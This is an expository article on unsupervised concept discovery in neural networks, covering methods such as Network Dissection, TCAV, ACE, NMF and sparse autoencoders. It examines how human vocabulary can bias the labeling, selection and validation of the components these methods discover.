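# Unsupervised concept discovery in neural networks and the labeling of what it finds

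## What concept discovery is and where human vocabulary could enter

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of methods for finding which distinctions a neural network makes, without specifying in advance which ones to look for. A neural network is a program that learns from examples, and what it learns is stored in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers who want to know why an image classifier labels a photo "zebra", or what a language model computes while it produces a rhyme, have to turn some of those numbers into statements a person can read. To do this, an algorithm first sorts the network's internal states into groups or breaks them into recurring parts, and then a person or a language model examines the results and names them.

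The names given to parts of the network come from human language, which developed around the things people needed to talk about. If a part is reported only when it can be named, a search that began with no list of concepts may still end with a list of familiar ones.

### Activations, directions and clusters

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that a layer computes for one input, or for one piece of it, such as a word or an image patch. Each entry in the list is a neuron, or unit. The fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 units, so each of its activations is a point in a 256-dimensional space.

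Either a cluster or a direction in that space can stand for a concept. A cluster is a group of points that lie close together. If nearly all of them come from patches of sky, the cluster stands for sky. A direction amounts to a set of weights, one for each unit. Multiplying each unit's value by its weight and adding the results gives a score. If striped things score high and everything else scores low, the direction stands for stripes. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a vector that represents the activations of all the inputs relevant to it.

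That definition conflates components, concepts and labels. A component is whatever a discovery method returns, before anyone names it. A concept is a distinction that a network or a person makes and uses, whether or not a word for it exists. A label is a word or description that someone gives a component. Much of the literature calls all three "concepts", which makes it easy to forget that finding a cluster doesn't tell us what it represents.

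The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts are directions. Under this hypothesis, the activation for an input x is roughly a sum, ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …, where each w is a direction and each ρ(x) is the degree to which x has the matching property. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes a weak version, that some concepts are represented this way, from a strong version, that all of them are, and notes counterexamples to the strong version in some models.

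### Why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with nothing obvious in common, so the simpler approach of reading neurons one at a time works only sometimes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the best-known explanation, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap.

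Shi and colleagues work through a small example that shows why representing two features with one number can be useful. Each feature is either on or off, and the layer stores the first feature minus the second. A value of +1 means the first is on, −1 means the second is on, and 0 means neither is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and also give 0. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². For features that each appear in one input out of a hundred, that is one input in ten thousand. The two features can therefore share one dimension with few errors, but anyone who inspects that number will find that it responds to two unrelated things.

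Neurons can also be polysemantic without crowding. If two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network, but under any of these accounts the unit of meaning may be a direction that cuts across many neurons, so the answer hardly affects where to look for concepts.

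Still, in at least one network, training lined up some recognizable concepts with individual neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that matched single neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer, then applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again. The count fell by 80 percent, even though the rotated layer supports classification exactly as well as the original.

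### Choosing the concepts first

To count matches, the same researchers built an image collection called Broden, whose annotations mark, mostly pixel by pixel, where scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors appear. They merged the annotations so that every class corresponds to an English word, and removed distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". For each unit, they took the strongest 0.5 percent of its responses, marked the image regions those came from, and compared the regions with each of the 1,197 annotated concepts. The score for each comparison is the area that the unit's regions and the concept both cover, divided by the area that either covers. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector and takes the label of its best match.

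Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will not score well if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from Broden. For units that people could interpret, they asked human raters whether a given phrase described most of the image patches that excite each unit. In AlexNet's first layer, raters accepted 82 percent of the phrases that people had written and only 37 percent of those from Broden. In the fifth layer, where units respond to objects and parts, the figures were 91 and 71 percent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's limited stock of colors and textures.

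Even in ResNet, which came out as the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units passed the 4 percent threshold, and only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any unit, according to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). A match also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for anything related to the concept.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed list with concepts that users define by example. To test the concept "striped" with its method, TCAV, a user collects photos of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random photos. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the direction for "striped". TCAV then calculates the share of zebra photos for which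 a small push along that direction would raise the network's zebra score. Because any set of images will produce some direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with fresh random photos and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent.

TCAV gives users more freedom to choose concepts, but someone still has to think of a concept, such as stripes, before testing for it. A high score for stripes doesn't reveal other distinctions that matter just as much to the network but that no user thought to illustrate. Kim and colleagues described the network's states as one space and human concepts as another, and an interpretation as a translation from the first into the second that may leave some of the first unexplained.

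### Finding the components first

The alternative is to name the components only after an algorithm has returned them. Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022) argue for this in *SegDiscover* on the grounds that concepts people define by hand are "biased towards concepts that humans find directly useful and easy to name". Their example of what gets left out is the piece of wall between a vent and a door, which is plainly visible but which few people have thought to name.

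SegDiscover cuts images into patches and runs the patches through a network that learned from the ImageNet photo collection without its labels. It clusters the resulting activations, then trains another network to refine the clusters using the whole image. On COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photos, it returned two clusters for people, one of faces and one of skiers, where the dataset's annotation has only "person". Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is free of the labelers' bias.

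It does show that clusters need not follow a dataset's labels, but it is much weaker evidence about vocabulary, because "face" and "skier" are ordinary English words. The evaluation also used human categories. For the numerical comparisons, the authors set the number of clusters equal to the number of labeled classes, 27 for COCO-Stuff, and scored the clusters by how well they agreed with those classes. A cluster for the wall between the vent and the door could have earned credit only as "wall". The authors also concede that removing the annotators does not remove bias in how people collected the images, and that a concept that is rare in the data may never form a cluster.

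A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on a set of concepts, then classifies it from those scores alone. Earlier researchers converted existing networks into this form using a predefined set of concepts, which assumes that the network encodes them, though this is hard to know beforehand. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption by extracting the concepts from the network's own activations.

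On ImageNet, the model reached 79.0 percent accuracy with 3,000 components, compared with 78.1 percent for a rival that started from a predefined list of concepts and ended up with 4,521. The original network scored 80.9 percent. The new model's accuracy does not depend on labels, because its classifier works with numbered components. It would be just as accurate if nobody had labeled component 1985 "saw blade". That label has some support, since removing the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw sharply reduced the activation's similarity to component 1985. The paper describes the method as a way to "effectively shift the concept selection step to after the concept discovery", which is more modest and more accurate than saying that it eliminates an assumption.

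It has become common to discover concepts first and name them afterward. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units, to find components in an image model, then names them from a large vocabulary. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that whether such tools are worth using depends on whether the concept is the input or the output. Sparse autoencoders have tended to do worse than simple classifiers or plain prompting when the concept is an input, as in "does this text mention dogs?" They work best when the concept is the output, as in "what makes people click on a headline?"

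Peng and colleagues call such outputs "unknown" concepts, but they explain in a footnote that an unknown concept may be familiar once somebody sees it. For example, a researcher can understand surprise well without having guessed that it predicts clicks. For working purposes, they define a concept by a description in natural language. This suits a social scientist looking for hypotheses, but it also means that a component nobody can describe does not count as a discovery.

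### Human concepts, machine concepts and words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as two overlapping sets, each with some concepts the other lacks. A search that doesn't start from a list of concepts might find the ones only machines have. Even where the sets overlap, they expect the human and machine versions of a concept to differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017. It tracked the sentiment of movie reviews fairly well, but its name can lead readers to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment even in cases nobody has checked.

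They state as a premise that humans and machines differ in this way. The best evidence they offer comes from games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond existing human knowledge, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So machine-only concepts exist, at least in a program that learned by playing against itself. The result also shows that a machine-only concept can become a shared one when a grandmaster learns it. It would be a much stronger claim that some concepts are alien, meaning that they matter to a network's computation but no translation into human concepts can capture them.

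The diagram leaves out words. People have plenty of concepts without names, like that stretch of wall. A network may draw a distinction that anyone would grasp at once from a few pictures, and a naming procedure may still miss it because the dictionary has no word for it. Human-vocabulary bias is the error that arises when a method can find, keep or report only concepts that people already have words for.

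A network trained on human text, or on photos that people sorted into categories, may draw many of the distinctions people draw, so a familiar label can be correct and doesn't by itself prove this bias. The bias occurs when a component would have received a familiar label whatever it was.

Human vocabulary can enter at the naming step in two ways. A researcher can discard a component because no label fits, or give it a forced label, a familiar word that does not fit. Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 allows a unit to take the label "cat" even when the unit's map and the cat regions share only 4 percent of the total area they cover. The coarseness of the map explains some of that mismatch, but not necessarily all of it. Raising the threshold leaves fewer units with doubtful labels but drops more units from the count. Forced labels are probably more dangerous than discarded components,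 because a researcher can report how many components went unnamed, whereas a wrong label looks just like a right one in the finished list.

A third possible outcome is a new word for the machine's version of a concept. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining such words, partly as a reminder that their meaning is still to be worked out.

### The order of the work

Human vocabulary can enter a typical concept discovery project at any of five steps, and in a different way at each. Naming is the most obvious place.

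1. Researchers choose the data and the discovery method. People collected the data, and every method has built-in expectations about what a concept looks like. SegDiscover, for instance, expects connected patches of pixels.
2. They check that the components belong to the trained network, since a tidy group of examples can also come from the data or from the method.
3. They name the components, from a fixed list of words or by free description.
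4. They score the names, usually by testing how well a label predicts when its component is active.
5. They deal with the components that still have no acceptable label, which may be noise, mixtures of several things, or concepts that nobody has a word for yet.

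## Choosing a discovery method and seeing what it assumes

Each discovery method limits the form a component can take. Clustering algorithms return only groups of nearby points, while algorithms that look for directions return only directions. If a network represents a distinction in some other form, the method will miss it or break it into pieces before labeling begins. Image-segment clustering, non-negative matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders each restrict the form differently.

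### Clustering image segments

ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation, explains one class of an image classifier at a time. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and ran it on 100 classes from ImageNet. For each class, such as "police van", they took 50 training photos and divided each photo three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments could capture whole textures, parts and objects. They resized each segment to the classifier's input size, filled the rest of the frame with gray, and recorded the activation at one of the later layers.

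K-means clustering then sorts the activations into 25 groups. The algorithm places 25 centers, assigns every activation to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Next comes the filtering. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each center, and it drops a whole cluster unless at least one of these holds:

- Its segments come from more than half of the photos.
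- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the photos, and it has more segments than there are photos.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are photos.

The last two rules presumably apply to the number of segments before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40. ACE then ranks the remaining clusters with TCAV, which Kim and colleagues developed to test the importance of concepts defined by examples.

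Fifty photos at 145 segments each make 7,250 segments. ACE keeps at most 1,000 of them, so it discards about six in seven before anyone looks at a cluster. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object that ACE does not measure how much information is lost with the discarded segments.

This method can find a concept only if the concept is a patch of neighboring pixels, its examples sit close together in activation space, and it recurs within one class. K-means also puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a patch that is both blue and striped cannot count as an example of both concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that more abstract concepts would be hard to extract this way.

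None of the filtering rules uses a list of words. They discard grass that appears in only one photo of a police van, even though grass is easy to label. People also found it much easier to see that a cluster belonged together than to agree on what to call it. Thirty participants correctly identified the odd one out among six segments 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for hand-labeled concepts. When asked for a one-word description, on average only 56 percent of participants gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

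### Non-negative matrix factorization

Clustering says which group an activation belongs to. Factorization says what it is made of. Stack n activations of d numbers each into a table A with n rows and d columns. Non-negative matrix factorization looks for two smaller tables, U with n rows and r columns and V with r rows and d columns, so that

A ≈ UV, with no negative number in U or V.

Each row of V is a direction, and each row of U gives the amounts of the r directions in one activation. If the directions are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), then the activation (3, 1, 2) is their sum, and its row of U is (1, 1). Because an activation can combine several directions, a patch can now be described as both blue and striped.

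Grobrügge and colleagues describe two image methods that work this way. ICE factorizes the activations at each position of a layer's grid. CRAFT factorizes the activations of square crops, which avoids the gray padding that ACE puts around odd-shaped segments. Users have to set r, the number of concepts, beforehand. Earlier studies used 10 or 25, values that Grobrügge and colleagues call arbitrary.

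U and V can't contain negative numbers, so directions can add to one another but never cancel. A concept that a network represents by lowering a unit's output therefore has no direction of its own. The table A can't contain negative numbers either, because no product of U and V would match them well. The method suits layers whose outputs are never below zero, as in many image classifiers, but it rules out codes like the one in the previous section that uses −1 to signal a feature.

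ICE also gives each concept a single direction. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) lets a concept fill a subspace, a flat region spanned by several directions. It clusters the activations into these subspaces and puts whatever they don't cover into a remainder, so users can see how much of a classifier's decision the concepts account for. In one example from Grobrügge and colleagues, the concepts account for 0.66 of the decision, and directions that belong to no concept account for the other third or so.

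### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions and, along with it, a quick way to compute how much of each direction an activation contains. For an activation x it computes

z = g(Wᵀx + b₁)

x̂ = Dz + b₂

The list z has one entry per SAE unit, and there are usually many more units than x has numbers. W and b₁ give every unit a raw score, and the function g turns most of the scores into zero. Each column of D is one unit's direction. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by that unit's entry in z, plus the constant b₂. Training adjusts W, D and the constants so as to minimize, over a large collection of activations,

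‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. R(z) penalizes activity, for instance by summing the entries of z or counting those above zero. λ sets how much error to accept for one fewer active unit.

Designs differ mainly in the activation function g. A ReLU autoencoder replaces negative scores with zero. JumpReLU zeroes every score below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k highest scores and needs no sparsity penalty, because k already limits how many units can be active.

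Unlike the rows of V, the columns of D may contain negative numbers, so the method also works on language models. But the method still assumes that each concept is a direction, that concepts add together, and that each one is absent from most inputs. An SAE can also miss a concept that hardly appears in its training data.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), proves that no method can avoid such restrictions in a closely related problem. A disentangled representation is one in which changing a single underlying factor of the data, such as the size of an object, changes a single number. The paper's theorem shows that when data come from two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to remix the factors so that every new factor depends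 on every old one while the overall distribution stays exactly the same.

Suppose pictures of a disc vary in size s and brightness b, which are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero in suitable units. The quantities u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2 are then also independent and follow the same bell curve. One program could draw discs directly from s and b, and another could start from u and v, compute s and b from them, and draw the same discs in the same proportions. A learner who has only the pictures can't tell which program made them. Raising u alone makes the disc both larger and brighter, so any representation that separates size from brightness is entangled with respect to u and v. Locatello and colleagues show that independent factors can also be remixed when their distribution is one that a rotation would change, such as a uniform one.

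They note that the theorem covers independent factors, though they expect it to extend further, and that it concerns arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. The theorem also concerns the factors behind a dataset, whereas concept discovery starts from the activations of a trained network. Training may give those activations preferred axes, as the rotation test on AlexNet suggested.

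Sparsity is one assumption that can decide between the two descriptions. Suppose size and brightness are replaced with two features that are each on in one input out of a hundred. In the original description, an input rarely has more than one active number. After the remix, both numbers are active whenever either feature is on. The SAE penalty therefore favors the original description, which is the right choice if the network's concepts really are rare and additive. The theorem requires some assumption, but it doesn't have to come from human language. Sparsity can be measured by counting active units.

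### How an autoencoder's design selects its concepts

Different SAE designs break the tie differently. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains these differences using a unit's receptive field, the region of activation space where the unit is active. A unit can cleanly represent one concept only if its receptive field can take the shape of that concept. To test this idea, the paper also introduces a fourth design, SpaDE, in which each unit's activity depends on the distance between the activation and the unit's reference point.

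| Design | Where a unit can be active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all the rest |
| TopK | In pyramid-shaped regions that open outward from the origin | Those that differ in angle and span similar numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a reference point | Those that lie at a distance from one another |

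The researchers made a two-dimensional dataset of several clusters, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate each outer cluster from the rest, but no line could isolate the clusters near the origin. They scored each unit by F1, which combines the share of the unit's activations that fall in the cluster with the share of the cluster's points that activate the unit, and equals 1 only when both are perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU units reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did only moderately well on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

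A second dataset had five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK uses the same number of units, k, for every input, and it explained 80 percent of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs could use more units for the higher-dimensional clusters.

SpaDE's success is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed it around the two properties they were testing. They say it is not a universal solution, since concepts may not separate by distance and its units can become too specialized. The experiments do show that two autoencoders can find different concepts in the same activations without either malfunctioning.

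Like SegDiscover's evaluation, their test on a real vision network measured only matches to human categories. The activations came from photos in ten ImageNet classes, and a unit scored well if it matched a class. SpaDE's units matched best throughout, with perfect scores for a few classes, including "French horn" and "gas pump".

### A circle that no label mentions

The cost of a wrong geometric assumption is easiest to see in a case simple enough to calculate. Suppose that the activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and that an autoencoder has k evenly spaced directions and rebuilds each activation from the nearest one alone. If the activation is at an angle θ from that direction, the closest the direction can come is cos θ times its own length, which leaves an error of length sin θ. No activation is farther than a = π/k from its nearest direction. Averaging sin²θ between −a and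 a gives the unexplained share:

1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)

This share is about 18 percent with four directions, 6 percent with seven, and 2 percent with twelve. For larger numbers of directions k, it is close to π²/(3k²), so doubling k cuts the error to about a quarter.

Two perpendicular axes can also reconstruct the circle exactly, with one unit for each end of each axis and two units active at a time. If the penalty is λ per active unit, the total loss is 2λ. Using only the nearest direction gives a loss of λ plus the reconstruction error, which is lower than 2λ once the error falls below λ. Adding enough directions always brings the error below λ, so an autoencoder with spare units will tend to divide the circle among many directions.

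A network might represent the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle. If a discovery method finds seven directions, one per day, the labels "Monday" to "Sunday" would all be correct, but they wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday or that Sunday leads back to Monday. Someone reading the list of components would notice nothing missing, so the circle would go unreported.

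With only four directions, the result is more misleading because it looks like a finding. If one direction points at Monday, the nearest-direction rule gives Monday its own unit and pairs Tuesday with Wednesday, Thursday with Friday, and Saturday with Sunday. Anyone who saw the last pair would label it "weekend". Rotating the four directions so that one points at Tuesday changes the pairs to Wednesday and Thursday, Friday and Saturday, and Sunday and Monday. The error is exactly the same, but no unit groups Saturday with Sunday. The "weekend" unit came from where the directions happened to fall, so it isn't evidence that the network represents weekends.

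Some language models arrange weekdays in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for structures of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the result. In both models, the days and months appeared in calendar order around circles that no single direction would have revealed. The years of the twentieth century did too in GPT-2.

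Researchers tested whether models use the circle representing the days of the week by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In the early layers, moving an activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can contain a shape without being able to do the task that the shape seems suited to.

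People recognized these circles because they already knew the calendar. The highest-ranked of the three was ninth among 1,000 groups on an automatic score for structures that do not reduce to single directions. Engels and colleagues didn't know whether they were failing to interpret some of the other high-scoring groups or whether few interpretable groups existed.

Calling the arrangement of days a circle may be an overstatement. Engels and colleagues observed that "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly toward Tuesday, as if the space between the days represented the hours between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shift, but it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing an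 activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama 3.1 8B predicted by less than 0.02 hours.

They also pushed activations around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In ordinary web text, the activations fell into seven clusters after they subtracted the shift that a passage causes equally in all seven days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, seven directions describe the model better than the calculation suggests, because the 6 percent error comes from points between the days that the model rarely uses. The labels still omit the order of the days. Weekdays are discrete, as Gupta and colleagues point out, and a concept like color might behave differently.

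In practice, an SAE divides up the weekdays much as it does in theory. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found units that responded selectively to particular days, though the borders depended on the design. TopK divided the space by angle, and an autoencoder with a standard penalty divided it along flat boundaries. Grouping directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to recover the groups for days, colors and temperature. Grouping units by how they are active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects one direction at a time may see a meaning that isn't there, as happens with the "weekend" unit.

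### Assumptions about geometry and assumptions about words

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that no use of machine learning in science meets what philosophers of science call the theory-free ideal, the hope that enough data will let researchers draw conclusions without theory. Reasoning from observed cases to new ones always needs background assumptions, a point that goes back to Hume. In a machine learning project, people make these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect and curate the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. According to Andrews, researchers who pretend to work without assumptions still make them, and risk mistaking arbitrary modeling choices for discoveries.

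Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this to SAEs in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone who uses an SAE assumes that concepts are sparse and linear. Choosing TopK or JumpReLU adds the assumption that a unit's small activations are seldom important, since these designs discard them. They say researchers make such assumptions because the structure seems likely to be there or because the results will be easier for people to understand.

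The argument is sound, and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues supports it, but Andrews uses "theory" for any prior conception of the subject. That covers both a sparsity penalty and a list of English nouns, which raise different worries. To tell them apart, we can imagine two distinctions in a network that have the same geometry and appear equally often in the data, but only one of which has a name. A method that would treat both alike makes an assumption about geometry, while one that would handle the unnamed distinction less well depends on vocabulary.

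By this test, ACE's frequency rules, the non-negativity constraint, and the choice between ReLU and TopK are all geometric or statistical assumptions. They can cause a method to miss a concept that has a name, as happened with the grass and the circle. A different SAE may recover such a concept, but better labeling won't. Still, the two kinds of assumption may overlap in practice. People are perhaps more likely to have named things that are compact, common and clearly separate, and clustering finds such things most easily too. If so, a purely geometric filter would unintentionally remove more nameless concepts than named ones.

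### Where words enter before anyone names a component

A discovery method can inherit human vocabulary from its data. ACE's 50 photos are all of police vans because people sorted ImageNet into classes with English names, and ACE filters clusters by how common they are within that class. Suppose a classifier treats wet surfaces alike, whether on vans, otters or umbrellas. ACE might discard wetness because it is too rare in any one class, even if it is common across the whole collection.

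Class-sorted data can still produce surprising findings about concepts that people already have words for. In the basketball class, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as more important than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photos that the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

A language model's data consist of words, so words probably affect its internal states. The model could have seven weekday states partly because there are seven weekday names. Gupta and colleagues tested part of this by removing the names and their abbreviations from the output before measuring the model's sensitivity. The sevenfold pattern weakened but remained. Whether or not the names contribute to the pattern, they are accurate labels for the seven states.

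Concept discovery can also start with segmentation. Grobrügge and colleagues developed HU-MCD, a version of MCD, to make MCD's concepts easier to understand. It cuts up photos with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects in almost any image. They use the model's finest segmentation, ignore pieces smaller than 1 percent of the photo, and set the number of clusters according to the average number of pieces per image. To avoid gray padding, they pass each piece's mask through the classifier's layers along with the photo, so that later layers can exclude what lies outside the piece.

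HU-MCD has no vocabulary in the strict sense, because the Segment Anything Model attaches no words to its outlines, but it tends strongly to treat as a unit what a person would. Huang and colleagues' stretch of wall between a vent and a door becomes a candidate only if the model outlines it. The original MCD takes activations from every position of a grid, which favors no particular object but produces blocky regions that are hard to interpret. HU-MCD's regions are clearer, but the way it selects them is less neutral. Its remainder measures how much of the decision the concepts fail to cover, although we can't tell from a large remainder whether the segmentation is the cause.

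Vocabulary bias is hardest to see when it enters through the choice of settings. Every method here has several, such as the layer, the number of clusters or directions, and the strength of the penalty. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three clustering algorithms and kept the combination of k-means and trimming that gave the best results. One of their aims was meaningfulness, which they describe partly in terms of different people attaching similar meanings to a concept. They also found that ACE sometimes returned apparent duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high importance. They left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the clusters could be merged into a single "ocean" concept. Merging them because English has one word for them would be a clear case of vocabulary bias, but in the published list it would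 look like routine cleanup.

It is hard to choose settings without labels for the true factors. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the method. They could not pick out the good models without such labels. The labels named things like shape and position, so a model that separated the data in an unfamiliar but equally valid way would have counted as a failure.

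This tension predates the popularity of deep networks. A topic model takes a collection of documents and returns topics, each an untitled list of words with probabilities. For years, researchers usually compared topic models by how well they predicted unseen documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) also asked people to judge the topics, for instance by spotting a word that did not belong among a topic's most probable words. They found that models that predicted better could have topics that made less sense to people. The odd-one-out test for ACE follows their example.

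A researcher who wants topics that are easy to title may therefore have to accept a model that fits the documents less well. The same tradeoff can arise when choosing the number of clusters or the sparsity penalty in an SAE. Fit isn't a neutral standard either, since a model that fits closely can still split a circular structure into separate components. But anyone who tunes for readable components can keep the less readable runs, report their error alongside the chosen run's, and check whether any component that recurred in them is missing from the chosen run.

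## Checking that the components belong to the trained network

A component can be easy to name even if the network never learned it. Suppose an SAE returns a unit that is active only on the word "dog". The label "dog" fits, but the unit may exist only because the same word always enters the model as the same list of numbers. It may also be an accident of the SAE's own training, which starts from random values. The activating examples would look the same whatever the unit's origin, and a good label makes people less inclined to check, so it is better to test where a component comes from before naming it. Researchers have tried replacing the network with an untrained one, retraining the SAE from a different random start, and changing the number of units.

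### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of the same models. One copy was Pythia before any training. In others, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes leaving the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input) unchanged. As a control, they kept the trained model but fed it new random noise each time a word appeared, so that a repeated word never produced the same input twice.

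They sampled 100 units from each SAE, and a language model described each unit from its activating examples. The model then used the description to judge which marked words in other passages actually activated the unit, and these judgments determined the label's score. The control scored near chance. The randomized networks scored far closer to the trained model than to the control, and for the largest Pythia, the trained and randomized results overlapped. The trained version scored more clearly above the randomized one in the smallest models.

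The likely explanation is that a random network passes on structure already in its input. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is sparse. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that nonlinear layers may also preserve or even sharpen this structure, but they did not determine how much each effect contributes in a language model.

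The units did differ in the range of words they responded to. In the randomized networks, most units responded to only one or a few words, at every depth. In the trained model, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find anything learned. They also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

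Being able to name a component is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a concept, and it is weakest for the components that are easiest to name. A language model receives text already split into words and pieces of words, so a component can represent a single word without any learning. A researcher who keeps the components with the best labels may be selecting those that reflect the input's vocabulary rather than concepts the network learned.

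Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the trained network and randomized the SAE instead. In one version, each unit's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). This SAE's units had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

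That result is less damning than it sounds, because the "random" directions could still contain a lot that the SAE had learned. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a perpendicular part of length 0.6, and two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The result from a stricter version is more worrying. It completely froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each unit, and about 30 percent of its units still scored above 0.7.

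### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values.

Units come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the weights that detect a pattern and once with the directions that rebuild the activation. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of units passed. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units, 30 percent passed. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the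 units in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Shared units were easier to name on average, but many unshared ones had good labels too. One unshared unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Anyone who had trained only the second SAE would not have found the first unit.

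A larger experiment confirms the link between stability and naming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each unit reappeared. In a typical SAE, about 52 percent of units reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Stable units had higher label scores and different kinds of labels. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 percent of the labels for unstable units and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1 percent and 32 percent, respectively. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable units with 88 percent accuracy from the label alone.

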